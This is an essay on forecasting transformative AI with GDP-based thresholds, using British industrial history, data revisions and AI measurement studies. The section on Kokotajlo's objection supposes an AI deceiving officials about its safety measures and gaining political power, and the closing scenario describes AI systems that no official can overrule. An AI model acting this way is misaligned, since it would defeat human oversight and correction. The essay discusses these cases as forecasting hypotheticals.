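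One combination of series and baseline does give the expected answer. Industrial output per person grew by 0.15% a year before 1663, 0.63% from then until 1822 and 1.62% afterwards, so its growth first exceeds ten times the pre-1663 rate in 1822. Someone looking back can usually find a series and a baseline that work, but a forecaster has to choose both before the event.

### The rules applied to farming

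No early farming population grew at anywhere near 10% a year. Thresholds defined as a multiple of an earlier growth rate are more interesting, but estimates of that multiple differ enormously.

| Evidence | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| American foragers, compared with a world that included farmers | 0.041% | 0.043% | 1 |
| Forager and farmer sites in Europe | 0.012% | 0.092% | 8 |
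| Roodman's world output, 10,000–5000 BCE and 4000–2000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.070% | 14 |
| Hanson's hunting and farming modes | 0.0003% | 0.076% | 246 |

The agricultural revolution therefore passes a tenfold test in two rows and fails it in the other two. A break test gives a clearer result for single regions, since population in most parts of Europe departed from steady growth at about the time farmers arrived. But Paul Christiano, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what they make. If farmers left more datable remains per person than foragers did, the estimated population would rise even if the actual population stayed constant.

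Any rule based on output per person would probably miss the agricultural revolution even with perfect data, because the extra output supported a larger population. The bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's uses output per person, so a similar transition could multiply total output many times without ever meeting the bet's threshold.

### Revisions that reverse the result

Walther Hoffmann's index, new in 1955, showed British industrial output growing by 3.8% a year between 1780 and 1801, but by 2001 Crafts, Harley and others had put growth at about 1.9%. In *A Plea for Errors* (2001), Feinstein and Thomas calculated a margin of error for Hoffmann's index. They judged each output series to be accurate within 10%, 25% or 50%, gave the industry weights errors of 25% to 75%, and combined the errors statistically. The resulting 95% range was 3.2% to 4.4%, so a bet in 1955 that growth was at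 least 3% a year would have looked safe even with this margin of error.

The range was too narrow because it covered random errors in Hoffmann's data but not error from his assumption that unmeasured industries had grown like the rest. When Feinstein and Thomas raised every assigned error by half, the range widened only to between 2.7% and 4.7%. Industrial growth slowed after 1801 in Hoffmann's index but sped up in the revised figures.

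Modern statistics have larger samples and better coverage, but revisions still change people's conclusions. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers and firms had not appeared in the national figures. He reversed this conclusion in March 2026, citing a large upward revision. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of job growth by about 403,000. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson then put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. The cut was only about a quarter of one percent of American employment, so that correction alone explains little of the rise.

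A forecasting question can deal with revisions to the data by naming the release that counts. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* accept any official release, except in close calls, which slightly favours MacAskill's side because one overestimate would settle the bet permanently, while an underestimate would leave it open until the next release. Waiting two years for a single named release would remove the advantage, though the winner would be paid later. A published margin of error also helps if a judge decides the results that fall within it.

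### Delay and lock-in

In 1769, the year of Watt's patent, a forecaster might have asked whether steam would transform the economy within sixty years. That question would have closed in 1829, when steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Even after growth rises, it takes time to be sure that it has. The equation that Crafts and Mills fitted implies that output per person typically strayed about 7% from its trend. After 1822 the new trend grew 0.76% a year faster than the old one, so the gap between them took about 18 years to reach 14%, twice the typical deviation. Victorian output probably fluctuated less than medieval output, which would have made the change detectable sooner.

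AI might show up in economic growth faster than past revolutions did. Christiano describes an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. But *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist for years without making most people richer.

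Forecasters can avoid the delay by predicting the cause instead of the effect. Open Philanthropy's forecast for 2036 required only that developments in AI had by then more or less "locked in" an impact as large as the industrial revolution's.

But nobody in 1810, Muehlhauser's example of such a date, could have known that the industrial revolution's impact was assured. On the fitted trends, total output had doubled since 1760, but output per person had risen only about 14%. People might have expected a long war or a run of bad harvests to end the rise. Historians can regard the outcome as settled by 1810 because they know what followed.

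A lock-in question therefore needs two dates. For example, judges could meet in 2060 to decide whether the outcome had been settled by 2036. If they met in 2036, their verdict would mostly reflect what people expected at the time. Waiting another 24 years for the answer is a serious drawback for forecasters, and the judges would still have to imagine what might have stopped the change.

### Kokotajlo's objection

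In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should forecast the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that it will come before world growth changes, in which case waiting longer for output to respond would not help.

Advances in AI would cause both events, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the economy, AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and firms would have to design products and build factories. Political influence might require much less. Kokotajlo imagines a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. A badly designed AI might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures worked. Rival governments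 might keep their best systems off the market, which would hold back growth while the technology advanced.

His precedent is European conquest. Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, along with the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world output was still roughly on its earlier trend, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

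The precedent shows that power can shift before output does, but it is a poor guide to how long the gap would be with AI. The conquests took two centuries, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He also accepts that growth could speed up before power shifts, and claims that the two events are only loosely connected.

AI's economic usefulness alone need not provide much warning of a point of no return. There are many more ways to be useful than to take control, so a critic might expect some growth to come first. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, which is a guess, and that by then AI could probably also cause a point of no return.

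Another objection is that world output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo replies that he prefers an imprecise definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. He also thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a better indicator. It would respond sooner than output, though investors can be wrong for years.

Kokotajlo's argument is strong on the question of how much time remains to make AI safe, but weaker on questions about transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, because a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution should eventually change output.

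### Recovery, catch-up and the choice of country

In a farming economy, output can jump when a good harvest follows a bad one. The equation for total output implies that it typically changed by about 6% from one year to the next. If those changes followed a bell curve, output grew by 10% or more in roughly one year in fifteen before 1781. Nadella's threshold would have produced dozens of false alarms if applied to single years.

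Moll proposed the bet's peak clause, which guards against a rebound from a recession, and MacAskill then posted the clause that counts only humans. Each man addressed the problem that could have made him lose the bet.

A peak clause does not exclude every false alarm. In the fitted trend, the Black Death raised output per person by 8% a year for about four years, even though total output fell. This was the fastest trend growth in output per person in more than six centuries, and it set a new peak. A future pandemic could have a similar effect if it killed many people but left buildings and machines intact. Also requiring total output to pass its old peak would exclude these false alarms.

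Catch-up growth needs a different remedy. A poor country can grow very quickly by adopting methods that richer countries already use, as China did for decades after 1980, and this can also speed up the growth of world output.

World figures can also hide a transformation. Growth in British total output more than tripled after 1781, but in Roodman's figures world growth did not reach ten times its 1500–1700 rate until 1870–1913. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another posting of his essay, Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first. A question about rich countries would largely exclude catch-up growth. It should also set a minimum country size, so that one small country with a new oil field cannot determine the answer.

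### Crediting one technology

If a question had required steam to account for most of the growth in British labour productivity, steam would have failed in every period, because its share was only about a fifth even between 1850 and 1870. A strict attribution rule can therefore exclude the technology people most associate with the industrial revolution.

AI's contribution is also hard to isolate because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains, national accounts include AI within broader categories such as software, semiconductors, research and IT services. Often nobody can identify which services use it. A rule that treated spending on data centres the same way as productivity gains from AI could also wrongly classify a construction boom as a transformation.

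Whether a forecasting question needs a clause attributing the growth to AI depends on its threshold. Kokotajlo considered what else could speed up world growth in the next twenty years or so, including space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thought all of them unlikely to. If growth reached 15% or 30%, there would be few plausible explanations other than AI, and the bet has no attribution clause. A question with a threshold of 5% or 6% does need one. The clause could require that AI contributed more to the acceleration than any other technology, which is a lower standard than requiring that AI caused most of it.

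### New and cheaper goods

GDP can also miss growth that has already happened. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how the economist William Nordhaus tested old ways of producing light in the mid-1990s. He burned 9 kilograms of wood and measured the fire's dim glow with a light meter for three hours, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) reports the results in hours of work. A Babylonian had to work 41 hours to buy as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. The same light took about five hours of work at the time of the American Revolution and less than one second by 1992. The amount of light an hour's work could buy therefore rose about eightfold between Babylon and 1776, and at least 18,000-fold in the next 216 years, or about 4.6% a year. A price index that treats candles and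 light bulbs as separate goods will miss much of this change and understate growth in real output.

The effect on GDP depends on how much people spend on such goods. If light made up 2% of spending and the price index missed a 4% annual fall in its price, measured growth would be 0.08 percentage points a year too low. For measured growth to be one percentage point too low, the index would have to miss price falls this large on a quarter of all spending.

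AI is improving much faster than lighting ever did. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year. It also estimates that the price of a token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell about 35-fold a year at a fixed level of performance. Because models gave answers that were 2.2 times as long each year, the effective price fell about 16-fold. With spending up 2.4-fold and prices down 16-fold, buyers got about 39 times as much each year. Including the slower growth of AI training, quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

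Almost none of this appeared in GDP. Prices fell nearly as fast as output rose, so revenue grew far more slowly. Firms also use much of AI's output to make other things, and GDP excludes such inputs to avoid counting them twice.

Korinek and McKelvey calculated an upper limit for the missing growth. If all the quality improvements had passed directly into final goods, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Adding 4 points to recent growth of about 2.4% gives a little over 6%, which is far below 15%. The missing growth is probably much smaller than this limit, because better test scores do not necessarily make AI more valuable.

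The quality adjustment is very uncertain. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an OECD index in which the price of AI models fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. Korinek and McKelvey's price index falls by 94% a year. The two indexes cover different products and periods, but with the same growth in spending, the OECD index implies that what AI users receive rises sixfold a year, while Korinek and McKelvey's implies a 39-fold rise.

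GDP also largely leaves out the benefits of free services. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average value was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, though the typical user in 2026 would have accepted about $11. Multiplied by the number of users, the averages imply yearly benefits of $116 billion and $172 billion. These totals could be too high or too low, because they rest on survey answers and 12% of respondents refused even $500.

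Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the benefit of generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026. The benefit had risen by $67 billion in a year, about 0.2% of American GDP. Adding that increase to GDP growth would hardly affect the result under any of the growth rules.

These omissions could become more important. Korinek and McKelvey accept that past errors in measuring computers and the internet were fairly small. They argue that those technologies mostly helped people work, so human time and attention limited the gains. AI that replaced people would not face the same limit. A question that runs for twenty years should therefore let judges consider estimates of missing output, even though today's estimates would not change a verdict.

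Historical GDP misses new goods too, which makes comparisons with the past fairer than they first appear, but the omissions may differ between periods. If the accounts missed 0.3 percentage points of annual growth after 1822 but none before, the growth rate of British output per person would have risen 4.9-fold instead of 3.8-fold.

### The case for using GDP anyway

The best argument for GDP rules is that governments already collect and publish the figures, and forecasters have no control over them. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test, but raising a large country's measured output by 15% would take an enormous change in production. GDP estimates also go back a long way, so forecasters can check how a rule would have worked in the past before they use it.

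Another advantage of high thresholds is that a lasting rise to 10% in a rich country would be strong evidence of something new, because the British trend never reached that level in more than six centuries. Failure to reach it would be much weaker evidence that nothing had changed. In mid-2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) was that world output would grow by about 9.4% a year five years after AGI, with a quarter of the probability above 23%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected far slower growth in the United States, even in the rapid scenario. Under either forecast, growth would probably not reach a 30% threshold even in a world with AGI.

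### A model question

A better question would use official output but deal with the faults in advance. One version is: "By the end of 2045, will output per person in a leading economy be at least one third above the highest level it had reached five years earlier?" The table gives the terms.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Series | Official real GDP per person, counting only humans; total real GDP must also be above its earlier peak |
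| Data vintage | The official figure available two years after the end of the year in question |
| Baseline | The highest yearly level reached at least five years earlier |
| Window | Any year from 2031 to 2045 |
| Region | Any country that, five years earlier, had at least 2% of world output and 60% of American output per person |
| Attribution | Published growth accounts credit AI, including investment in it, with more of the acceleration than any other technology |
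| Fallback judges | Three economists, named when the question opens, decide if the series ends, the rise is between 32% and 35%, the growth accounts conflict, or credible estimates of missing output would change the result |

A rise of one third in five years requires growth of 5.9% a year. That is about 3.5 times the 1.7% a year that American output per person has averaged since 1820. The British growth rate rose 3.8-fold after 1822, so the threshold requires a similar acceleration. It is lower than most thresholds in use because it is based on the size of Britain's acceleration instead of an assumed tenfold one.

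A five-year window would have been useless for Britain, where one harvest could change output by more than five years of trend growth. It is more reasonable for a modern economy, because growth of 5.9% a year would put output per person about 22% above its old trend after five years, more than an ordinary boom would produce. But any multiple high enough to exclude the British false alarm of 1663 would also exclude 1822, when growth rose by a much smaller factor.

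The judges need to be chosen at the start. MacAskill and Moll's bet leaves that choice until later, when the two sides may already be in dispute and find it harder to agree.

The question still does not cover lock-in or loss of control. In 2060, the same judges, or successors they appoint, could answer a second question about when the outcome became difficult to reverse. Loss of control needs its own question, with evidence about who can overrule or shut down important AI systems.

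### Two invented futures

In the first future, the United States has a deep recession in 2035 and then a long boom. The table shows the first official estimates.

| Year | Output per person | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 100 | – |
| 2035 | 92 | −8.0% |
| 2036 | 99 | 7.6% |
| 2037 | 108 | 9.1% |
| 2038 | 118 | 9.3% |
| 2039 | 128 | 8.5% |
| 2040 | 138 | 7.8% |

Output per person in 2040 is 38% above the 2034 peak, which is the baseline, and 50% above the bottom of the recession. The official figure available two years later lowers the 38% to 36%, which is still enough. Total output is also above its old peak. Growth over the six years averages 5.3% a year, 3.6 percentage points more than the old trend. Growth accountants credit AI with 1.6 of those points and no other technology with more than 0.5. The answer to the model question is therefore "yes". The same boom would not win MacAskill's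 bet, because output per person is never 15% above the peak of a year before.

In the second future, AI does most office work and research by 2032, at lower cost than people. Construction, medicine and energy change slowly because of regulation and a shortage of equipment. Output per person grows by 3% a year, or 16% over five years. Even if statisticians missed a full percentage point of growth every year, the rise would be only 22%, so the judges have no reason to intervene. By 2036, governments and banks depend on AI systems that no official can effectively overrule.

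The output question resolves "no", and nothing in the official figures suggests that anything decisive has happened. The judges in 2060 might date the lock-in to 2036, and a separate question about control could have been resolved that year. Transformative AI would have arrived in 2032 by Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages.
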